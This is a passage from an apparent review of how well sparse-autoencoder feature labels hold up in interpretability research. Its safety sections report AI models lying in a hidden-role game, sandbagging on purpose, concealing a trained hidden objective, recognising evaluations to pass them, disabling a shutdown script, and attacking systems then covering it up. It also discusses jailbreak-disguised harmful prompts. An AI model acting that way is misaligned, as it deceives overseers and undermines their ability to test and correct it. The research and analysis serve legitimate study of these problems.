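If labels describe inputs because explainers see only inputs, the obvious remedy is to show the explainer what the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix W_U that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

The largest entries of w correspond to the tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. Computing w takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most.

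To test whether a label describes a feature's effect on the output, the researchers amplified the labelled feature while the model continued three open-ended prompts, and did the same for two random features. They ran all three interventions at equal strength, as in intervention scoring. A judge chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. To test whether the label describes the inputs that activate the feature, they had a language model write sentences that should and should not activate it. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average.

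Labels written from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and labels written from promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels written from both kinds of evidence did best, improving on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests for Gemma 2 features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, but the pattern held across several models and thousands of features.

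They also compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma 2 features by hand. The labels were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The sample contained only labels that had passed both tests, so it probably overstates how often an input label predicts the feature's effect.

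Output labels also helped find inputs that activate "dead" features, which are not active on anything in the reference dataset. Prompts built from output labels and promoted tokens activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features tested and 9% of those in the computing blocks. Many of these features therefore only seemed dead because the dataset lacked inputs that activate them.

### What the weights add

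Liu and Deng (January 2026, later revised) do not use an explainer. They use the same projection onto output tokens and check whether the ten most promoted tokens belong together, by spelling and by the model's own measure of similarity, and whether the effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent set of tokens. These percentages depend on thresholds they calibrated on one layer, so they are a rough guide to how many features have an effect that a few words could describe.

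They then ablated coherent features on the prompts that activated them most. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the coherent feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent token set. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the comparison features. These are best cases because each feature was at its strongest, and the test measured the size of the change but not its direction. Still, the results show that the top token in the projection is often one the feature affects.

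Neither kind of label would reveal what some other features do. In a transformer, attention heads determine how much to draw on each earlier token by matching a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one. Liu and Deng found features whose directions strongly affect this matching in the next layer. Ablating one that shapes queries typically changed the targeted attention at least 43 times as much as ablating a comparison feature. Such a feature may be active on recognisable text but promote no recognisable word, because it changes which earlier tokens the model draws on.

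The projection is also less reliable in early layers, because later layers transform what a feature adds to the residual stream. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary" and whose top promoted tokens are all spellings of "primary". Its activations and its projection would therefore give it the same label. Yet moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", a likely next word after "primary". A feature in layer 22 had "hair" as its top promoted token, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

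### AxBench and the replies to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of labelled features against simpler methods. It used 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four SAEs, two for Gemma-2-2B and two for Gemma-2-9B, and treated each label as a concept to detect and to steer towards. For detection, a language model wrote texts that contained the concept, along with hard negatives that used related words in other senses. Detection was scored by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

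For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards the concept. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), and the score was the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. The table shows averages over the four settings.

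| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

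The last two rows are the most informative about labels. When Wu and colleagues used example texts to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept, instead of relying on labels, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The labelled feature was often a much worse detector of its concept than another feature in the same SAE. Part of the gain may be spurious. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a feature could pick up the difference in style. The high score for counting words also suggests that the texts were easy to tell apart.

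Choosing features that detect the concept more accurately did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results partly to the labels, which tend to describe single tokens rather than more abstract concepts.

Arad and colleagues blame the choice of features. They amplify each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the tokens it should promote become likely. If r is the rank of the best-placed of these tokens, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

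$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

The input score measures whether a feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones.

After Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, close to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the AxBench figures. Their own unfiltered features already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the LoRA averages cover all of them. The filter identifies features that are good for steering, but it does not make the labels on the discarded features more accurate.

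In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead changed the labels by matching features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches per forum. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA in several forums, though prompting still did better. On the concept rating alone, which is the part that depends on the label, most of the gap between steering and prompting disappeared.

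Jørgensen and Hansen included Arad and colleagues' output score in their pipeline, but removing it made little difference. Labels based only on inputs therefore predicted the effects well, a result they call surprising. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a good input label can also be a good output label. It covers only the closest matches for popular topics with at least 50 tagged posts each, so it provides little evidence about rare or abstract concepts.

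Label scores only weakly predict how well an SAE steers the model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared 90 SAEs on label score and AxBench steering score, and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298. This means that if one SAE had a better average label score than another, it also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation fell to about zero when the comparison used only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how often an individual label is wrong about its feature's effect.

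### A refusal feature that behaves as labelled

In one safety-related case, researchers used a feature's label to make a specific prediction, which was correct. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

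The model apparently still represented the right answer, since a feature labelled "correct answer" was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The problem arose in the attention heads that normally pick out that option, which now gave both options similar attention. Accuracy was 48.1%, about what guessing would produce, so the mechanism seems to have made the choice roughly random rather than reliably steering the model to the wrong answer.

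One feature stood out in these heads. Across a broad collection of text, it was active where the model recognised a harmful request and offered an alternative, so the researchers labelled it "refuse and redirect". If the label was right and the feature caused the failures, suppressing it should restore the correct answers. Doing so raised accuracy to 93%, as did suppressing only the feature's influence on the queries of some middle-layer heads.

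This is stronger evidence than most steering results. Damaging the model at random would tend to leave accuracy near 50%, so general disruption is unlikely to have raised it to 93%. Before steering the feature, the researchers had also labelled it from other text and identified a way it could affect the output. In those heads, the feature reduced attention to tokens that activated "harm detection" features, with an interaction 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

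The label on the other half of the mechanism, "harm detection", predicted its feature's effect less well. If the feature marks the correct option as harmful, suppressing it there should also restore the answer, but this did not work consistently. Making the wrong option look harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, and the success of one refusal feature does not show that other safety labels, such as those for deception, are equally reliable.

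In a driving model, what a feature responded to also tended to match its effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images so that the car should stop. For the features that responded most to the edits, it compared each feature's response with the change in braking when researchers amplified that feature. The comparison doesn't show how the other features behave.

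### What steering cannot show

Steering tests usually use one strength, but the result can depend on the strength chosen. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers 87.5% of the time when asked about its identity. When the feature was amplified at a moderate strength, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. Based on the label, amplification should have kept the disclaimers frequent or made them more so.

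Much of that text was already breaking down, and only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner evidence, because the model replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" and stayed coherent. The researchers also found that the usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, detected no problems in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A steering result can therefore look like a clean change of topic when the model is partly broken.

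Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then jointly suppressed three features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled them with placeholder text. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers with all three suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount, so the size of the change does not explain the placeholder text.

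They conclude that the model needs the three features jointly to write grounded text, but their test doesn't establish this. They had selected features that were more active on introspective answers than on recipes and similar instructions, and they subtracted a fixed amount of each direction whether or not the feature was active. On a recipe, this probably removed little and mostly pushed the model into an unfamiliar state. Setting the three features to zero would have better tested whether recipes depend on them.

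Even moderate interventions can produce activations that a model does not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple case. Suppose a model's normal activations for some class fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper reports similar departures in real models for several common methods, including SAE reconstructions. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model does not normally use, and these can produce the result the researchers expected.

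Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample of this kind from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. A small version shows how it works. Let an activation have two parts, (a, b). The first part, a, is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second part, b, affects the output but is always 0 on real text. Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which is more active when the concept is present and so would earn an accurate input label. If researchers start from a text without the concept and copy in the value of v from a text with it, the activation becomes

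$$(0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\big)$$

The output changes because b is no longer 0. The label has passed both an input test and an intervention test, even though the model never uses the concept this way without the intervention. The direction would still be useful for controlling the model, but the label would be wrong as an explanation of its ordinary behaviour.

A feature can also affect more than its label names. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that intervening on features linked to facts about cities and countries could shift the output in several ways at once, so an intervention meant to change one fact may also change related answers.

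Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest three controls that make unwanted explanations less likely: replacing a feature's activation with values it takes on real text, making edits of the same size elsewhere, and measuring effects that the label does not predict. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives an example of the second control in Gemma 3. The researchers made the same interventions at two neighbouring tokens. Both pushed the activations a similar distance from their normal values, but only one had a marked effect on the confidence the model stated, whereas general disruption would have affected both.

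## Have labels held up in safety investigations of language models?

Safety investigators often look for behaviour that a model's words would not reveal, such as lying, hiding a goal or deliberately doing badly on a test. In the most direct test so far of labels for such behaviour, features with labels like "deception" mostly stayed inactive while models lied. Labelled features have helped in other investigations, usually where the investigators could check them against other evidence.

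### Features labelled "deception" in a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether labels hold up in a safety investigation, using a situation in which lying is the best move. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which the players secretly belong to two teams. The model reads an invented transcript and learns that it is the hidden leader of the smaller team. In the sixth round, the other players ask it which team it is on. The rules forbid lying but allow the next president to pardon it, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

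All 38 models lied at least once, which is a low bar because a model that lies one time in ten has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. The number of trials also varied from 2 to 30 per model, so the results can't support precise comparisons between models. But the researchers only needed clear examples of lies to test labels, and the game provided them. They could tell from the assigned role whether a statement was false, which investigators of real models seldom can.

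DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for features whose automatic labels contained words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. That label may be right, but the game is about hidden roles, so the feature might be just as active when a player tells the truth. The paper does not report activations for honest players. Its appendix also describes two of the supposedly inactive features as "consistently flagged", but does not make clear whether this refers to the keyword search or to their activity.

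They then tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, in a version of the game that replaced the political teams with snails and slugs. The researchers picked more than 100 features by hand, with labels about deception, identity, scheming and concealment, and turned them up and down between −1 and +1. Llama still claimed to be a snail, even when they turned the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" fully down or fully up. With the same tool, turning down features labelled for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked at least for a simple topic.

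The appendix lists three exceptions. Turning three features fully down together occasionally prevented lying, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature labelled for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning a feature labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" fully up made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest. This last effect is related to the feature's label, although the label describes the victims of a lie rather than the liar.

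The steering results are less independent of the activation results than they look. If a feature is inactive during a lie, removing its contribution changes nothing, so the model should go on lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues list activations for Gemma's features but steer Llama's, so no single feature went through both tests. They also describe the effects of steering without giving the rate of lying for each feature. They call their findings preliminary. They show that searching for "deception" and watching the features it returns is an unreliable way to catch a lie, but not how often it would fail.

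### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

One explanation is that these features track text about deception. The top-activating examples behind a "deception" label may come from novels, news reports and essays that describe people lying, and a lie itself need not resemble those descriptions. For example, whether "I am a snail" is a lie depends only on the role assigned earlier.

The table shows how an experiment could separate the two possibilities.

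| | The speaker is a slug (lying) | The speaker is a snail (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Words mention deception | "I'm a snail and would never deceive you" | "I'm a snail and would never deceive you" |
| Words do not mention it | "I am a snail" | "I am a snail" |

A feature for the topic of deception should be active in the top row, and a feature for the act of lying should be active in the left column. The ordinary detection test contains mostly web text, so a feature for the topic can score well and receive a label that an investigator then takes to describe the act. The label is accurate about the text, but the investigator misapplies it. A single feature can track both the topic and the act, as Templeton and colleagues' feature for security vulnerabilities seemed to, but investigators have to check whether it does.

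Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. The researchers also ran the Gemma features on transcripts from earlier work by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 plays a stock trader and hides from its manager that it used inside information. The features were mostly inactive even though Gemma was only reading about these lies. They may respond to words associated with deception and not to every depiction of it, which would make their labels too broad even for text the model reads.

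DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the automatic labels may be wrong, or lying may arise from computations spread over many features. The SAE may also lack a feature for lying at the layer they examined. Or, because the prompt asked the model to play a game, the model may represent its statement as a move in that game, and "deception" would then be the wrong word for it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

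The same paper reports that feature activations worked better without labels. The team used 149 prompts to tempt Llama 70B to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses into those that executed the trade, found it but didn't execute it, or refused. They compared average feature activity for trades and refusals, using one SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and another for the 70-billion-parameter model. In a two-dimensional plot that places similar cases close together, trades and refusals formed separate clusters for both SAEs.

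This probably doesn't reveal information about ethics that the labels missed. The researchers published labels for four of the features that best separated the groups: quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions, and trade execution code. A response that places an order contains quantities and trading commands, and a refusal mostly doesn't. If the activations covered the responses, these features could separate the groups by format alone. If they covered only the prompts, the features could separate the groups by the prompts' wording. The smaller model's features also separated responses that the larger model had written, which the text explains more easily than a decision inside the model does.

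In the trading case, the labels look accurate and give a useful warning about what the clusters represent. The comparison with the game is also uneven, because executing a forbidden trade is openly visible, while the lie in the game is hidden in an ordinary sentence. The paper reports no accuracy on unseen prompts, and ranking about 65,000 features on 149 prompts risks the false discoveries that knockoffs are meant to limit.

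### Do deception features show that a model means what it says?

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, use deception labels to support a much larger claim. They first gave seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families a prompt that tells the model to focus on its own focusing. When asked about direct subjective experience afterwards, the models described some in 66–100% of trials. In three control conditions, six of the seven almost never did. (The exception, Claude 4 Opus, described experience in every trial without any preparation.)

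The models might have been role-playing. To test this, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and the same Goodfire SAE, and chose features with labels about deception and role-play. They gave Llama the self-focus prompt, asked "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly. They varied each feature between −0.6 and +0.6, with ten random seeds at each setting. For the six features they plot, Llama answered yes almost every time when they turned the feature down, and much less often when they turned it up.

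If the claims of experience were an act, suppressing role-play should have made them less common. It made them more common, so Berg and colleagues treat the result as evidence against mere performance, though not as direct evidence of consciousness. Their inference depends on the labels accurately describing how the features affect the output. For example, turning down "acts of deception and dishonesty" has to make Llama more honest, rather than just change its answers in some other way.

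The researchers checked this by applying the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. Suppressing the features made the answers more truthful. This is a sensible test because the questions have known answers and are unrelated to consciousness. But a model can repeat a misconception without representing it as false, either because it has learned the misconception or because it is imitating the kind of text in which it appears. A feature for misleading content in general could therefore pass the test and still be weak evidence of whether Llama is lying about itself.

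One of the six features in Berg's study is labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw's team fully turned down a feature with the same label in their game, and Llama still lied. It is presumably the same feature, since both teams used Goodfire's SAE for the same model. If it controlled honesty in general, turning it down should have had some effect in the game too. Both results could be explained if the game's instructions favoured lying too strongly for one feature to overcome, while the answer to the question about consciousness was easier to change. But the feature would then be a poor way to decide which answer is honest.

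Suppression might also make Llama more inclined to say yes to anything. Asking the steered model similar questions whose correct answer is no would test this. Suppression might instead weaken the voice chat models usually use to describe themselves, as happened when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered features labelled for AI disclaimers. In either case, the features would have a repeatable effect on the answers, but their labels would give the wrong reason for it. Nobody knows the right answer to the consciousness question, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

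### A label that described sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous capability from evaluators. Researchers interested in whether models can recognise tests were browsing Goodfire's list of feature labels for Llama 3.3 70B when they found one that described sandbagging almost exactly: "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". They set out to test whether features like this could be used to make a sandbagging model show its true ability.

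They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama answered 58.6% correctly when told to do its best and 15.6% when told to underperform. The researchers then steered it with 15 hand-picked features, at two strengths in each direction, and measured how much of the gap closed. If a is the accuracy with steering, the recovery rate is

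$$R = \frac{a - 0.156}{0.586 - 0.156}$$

Some features related to sandbagging or awareness of being tested did better than unrelated ones. However, turning up a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers could not explain why. Features labelled for achieving the best performance and for emphasising accuracy had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected them to help.

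The choice of questions makes partial recovery hard to interpret. Each has four options, so a model that guessed at random would score 25%, well above the sandbagging model's 15.6%. To score that low, Llama must have been using what it knew to avoid right answers. Any disturbance that reduced it to guessing would produce a recovery rate of

$$\frac{0.25-0.156}{0.43} \approx 0.22$$

without bringing back any knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that steering may have acted as noise, and they did not compare it with random directions on the same questions. They also excluded unreadable answers from the calculation, which changed the results.

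A much simpler intervention, adding a sentence that told Llama it was now deployed and not in an evaluation, was effective. The researchers don't expect this to work on a model that sandbags competently, and the sandbagging here came from an instruction, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model with its own reasons to underperform. The evidence for the label is mildly positive at best. An investigator could use the label as a reason to test for sandbagging, but not as a sign of how much ability a model is hiding.

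### When labelled features helped

Investigations have gone better when investigators could check whether features were relevant by some means other than their labels. The strongest example is an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

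In this case the organisers could confirm the answer because they had given the model its objective. The training data also contained documents about the reward models' flaws, so a team that found a suspicious feature could search the data for its source. But the game tested whole investigations, and the successful teams had several tools. We can't tell from their success how many labels they read, how many were wrong, or whether they would have found the objective without labels.

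A later analysis of an open-source copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, shows how an investigator can distinguish concealment from the wording that accompanies it. The analysis used 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. Of 65,536 SAE features, 43 differed between the two kinds of response after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Two of the features were most active on stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model" and "That's an excellent question".

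The control was to run the same responses through ordinary Llama, which has no hidden objective. If a feature also distinguishes concealing responses in that model, it must be responding to the wording. The table shows how much more active four features were on concealing responses. The difference for the last feature did not pass the strict correction, but it reappeared in repeated runs.

| Feature | Model with the hidden objective | Ordinary Llama |
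|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (generic AI self-description) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

About half of the difference for feature 53054 was already present in ordinary Llama, and the difference for feature 57634 was larger there, so it would be a mistake to label either one "concealment". Feature 33404 is a better candidate because it distinguished the responses only after the training. But the pairs appear to come from the data that taught the model to conceal, so this feature may mark responses that training had rewarded. The analysis did not include steering, which could have shown whether the feature contributes to concealment.

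OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature has better causal support. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. They looked for SAE features that became more active after this training. In ordinary text, one of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona".

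Amplifying the feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from others. In a separate test that did not use the SAE, the researchers gave a reasoning model similar training, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on a different persona. These results support the claim that the feature influences malicious behaviour across many topics. They give weaker support for the word "persona", since a feature for hostile speech could pass some of the same tests. The researchers found the feature by starting from a known change in behaviour and named it afterwards, so they did not rely on an existing label.

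Anthropic has used features in the tests it runs before releasing a model. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

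That direction was a steering vector, not an SAE feature, and according to the post, SAEs did no better. The same assessment also used SAE labels. According to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, some features that became more active on the test transcripts during training had labels about fake or suspicious content. This supported the suspicion that the model had learned to spot artificial situations. Independent evidence came from the model's behaviour. Sonnet sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, and it behaved worse when researchers suppressed the relevant representations. The suppression result needs the usual comparison with random changes of the same size.

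The 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 also used natural language autoencoders, which describe a whole activation in sentences instead of labelling separate features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The team checked its findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

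These cases are also subject to selection bias, because researchers are more likely to publish features that led to a finding than labels that they investigated without result. The successes show that a label can usefully guide an investigation, but they can't be used to estimate the share of safety labels that are accurate.

### Detecting harmful intent

A monitoring system needs more than an occasional good lead. It has to recognise a danger repeatedly, on prompts that nobody has examined. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 on whether SAE features could do this for harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for help with something harmful. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. If x is the model's activation vector and f_i(x) the activation of feature i, the two kinds of classifier compute

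$$\text{dense probe: } w \cdot x + b \qquad\qquad \text{SAE probe: } \sum_{i \in K} v_i\, f_i(x) + c$$

The dense probe can use every number in the vector, while the SAE probe can use only a small set K of features, or just one in the simplest case. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier built from a few meaningful features would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

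The test set distinguished harmful requests from harmful text. Some prompts used a jailbreak to disguise a harmful request. Others contained the same kind of harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. A feature that responded only to mentions of weapons or poison would be active on both. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

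On Gemma 2 9B, the dense probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers used known answers to choose these features and did not use the features' labels. The result still limits how accurate labels in this dictionary can be. If no single feature tracks harmful intent, any feature labelled "harmful request" will miss some harmful requests or respond to harmless ones. A better explainer could describe these errors more accurately but could not remove them. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the SAE failed to learn the concept or the model doesn't represent it as a single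 unit. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE seems to have discarded some of the relevant information.

The features were more useful for finding faults in the data. The team used them to discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed those differences before running the comparison. This may have helped the dense probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on them. Labels for such features are easy to verify, for example by counting the prompts that end in a bracket.

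*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar comparison across many classification datasets. SAE probes sometimes performed best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. The researchers also found misleading correlations and poor-quality data with simple methods that did not use an SAE.

Tatsat and Shater (2026) argue in *Beyond the Black Box* that a weaker detector may still be worth having if its labels explain its alarms. Their system monitors AI agents before they act, predicting whether an agent needs an external tool and how risky its next action is. A probe on the raw activations predicted better, but the researchers kept the SAE version so that a person reviewing a warning could see which features had triggered it.

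The benefit depends on the labels being right, and accurate predictions don't show that they are. A probe can predict well from a mislabelled feature, and the reviewer would then see a correct alarm with a false explanation. The paper also tests how important features are by removing them from the probe's input. This shows what the monitor relies on but, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, not what causes the agent to use a tool. If a danger is rare, most of the alarms could also be false.

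### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give less priority to fundamental SAE research. They based this decision on the harmful-intent results, which they did not consider sufficient alone, and on other groups' disappointing results in steering, classification and making models forget information. They were also worried that people had found so few practical tasks where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

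*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that during 2024 the team judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features, and later concluded that this said little about whether SAEs were useful. The team now prefers to measure progress on concrete tasks and to try simple methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations. The post still recommends SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset when the researcher already knows what to study.

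Anthropic changed its priorities for different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading its written reasoning may reveal fewer problems, and methods that examine activations become more urgent.

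Neither decision is evidence about the accuracy of labels. The experiments DeepMind cites would be equally strong evidence if the team had carried on as before, and they mostly concern what features can do, not how well people describe them. A laboratory's choice of projects also depends on its deadlines, staff and alternatives. Anthropic's shift partly reflects a growing need to look inside models. Lindsey points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and writes that investigating them often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

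## Have labels held up in medicine, biology and text analysis?

Scientists who use labelled features can often check a label against something outside the model, such as a curated protein database, an altered photograph or a fresh set of documents, whereas safety investigators seldom know the right answer in advance. A label has to be right if it is used as a finding that someone will act on, but one used as a hypothesis only has to suggest something worth testing, because the next test can reject it.

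### Generated images and a skin cancer model

SemanticLens, a tool that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, labels neurons in image classifiers. It relies on CLIP, a kind of model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where a picture lies close to a fitting description. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes the 30 images that activate it most, crops them to the part the neuron responds to, and averages their CLIP vectors. It then compares this average v with every label on a fixed list and picks the label k with the highest value of

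$$s(v, u_k) - s(v, u_0)$$

Here s is cosine similarity, u_k is the vector of the label, and u_0 is the vector of an empty text template. If no label reaches a set threshold, the neuron stays unlabelled.

To test a label, the researchers had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, draw 40 pictures for every label on the list. Let A be the neuron's average activation on the pictures for its own label, and let A_low and A_high be its lowest and highest averages for any label on the list. The label's score is

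$$\text{score} = \frac{A - A_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

A label scores 1 if no other label's pictures activate the neuron more, and 0 if none activate it less. The table shows averages for 200 neurons near the output of two classifiers.

| Label list | ResNet50v2 | Random labels | VGG16 | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
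| 531 object parts and attributes | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 1,344 parts, colours and textures | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The labels are much better than random ones. But outside the ImageNet classes, which the networks were trained to recognise, the pictures for a typical label activate the neuron only about half as much as the best pictures do, measured from the lowest response. In the earliest layer tested, labels from the longest list scored 0.53, compared with 0.51 for random labels. The score also barely penalises labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles may activate it as much as pictures of other dogs, so "poodle" could score close to 1.

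Dreyer and colleagues used the labels to audit a model that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. Some neurons matched signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil. Others matched things that should not affect a diagnosis, including red skin, blue plasters and rulers. By the researchers' measure of relevance, the model relied heavily on red skin and plasters when it predicted "other", and slightly more on rulers when it predicted melanoma.

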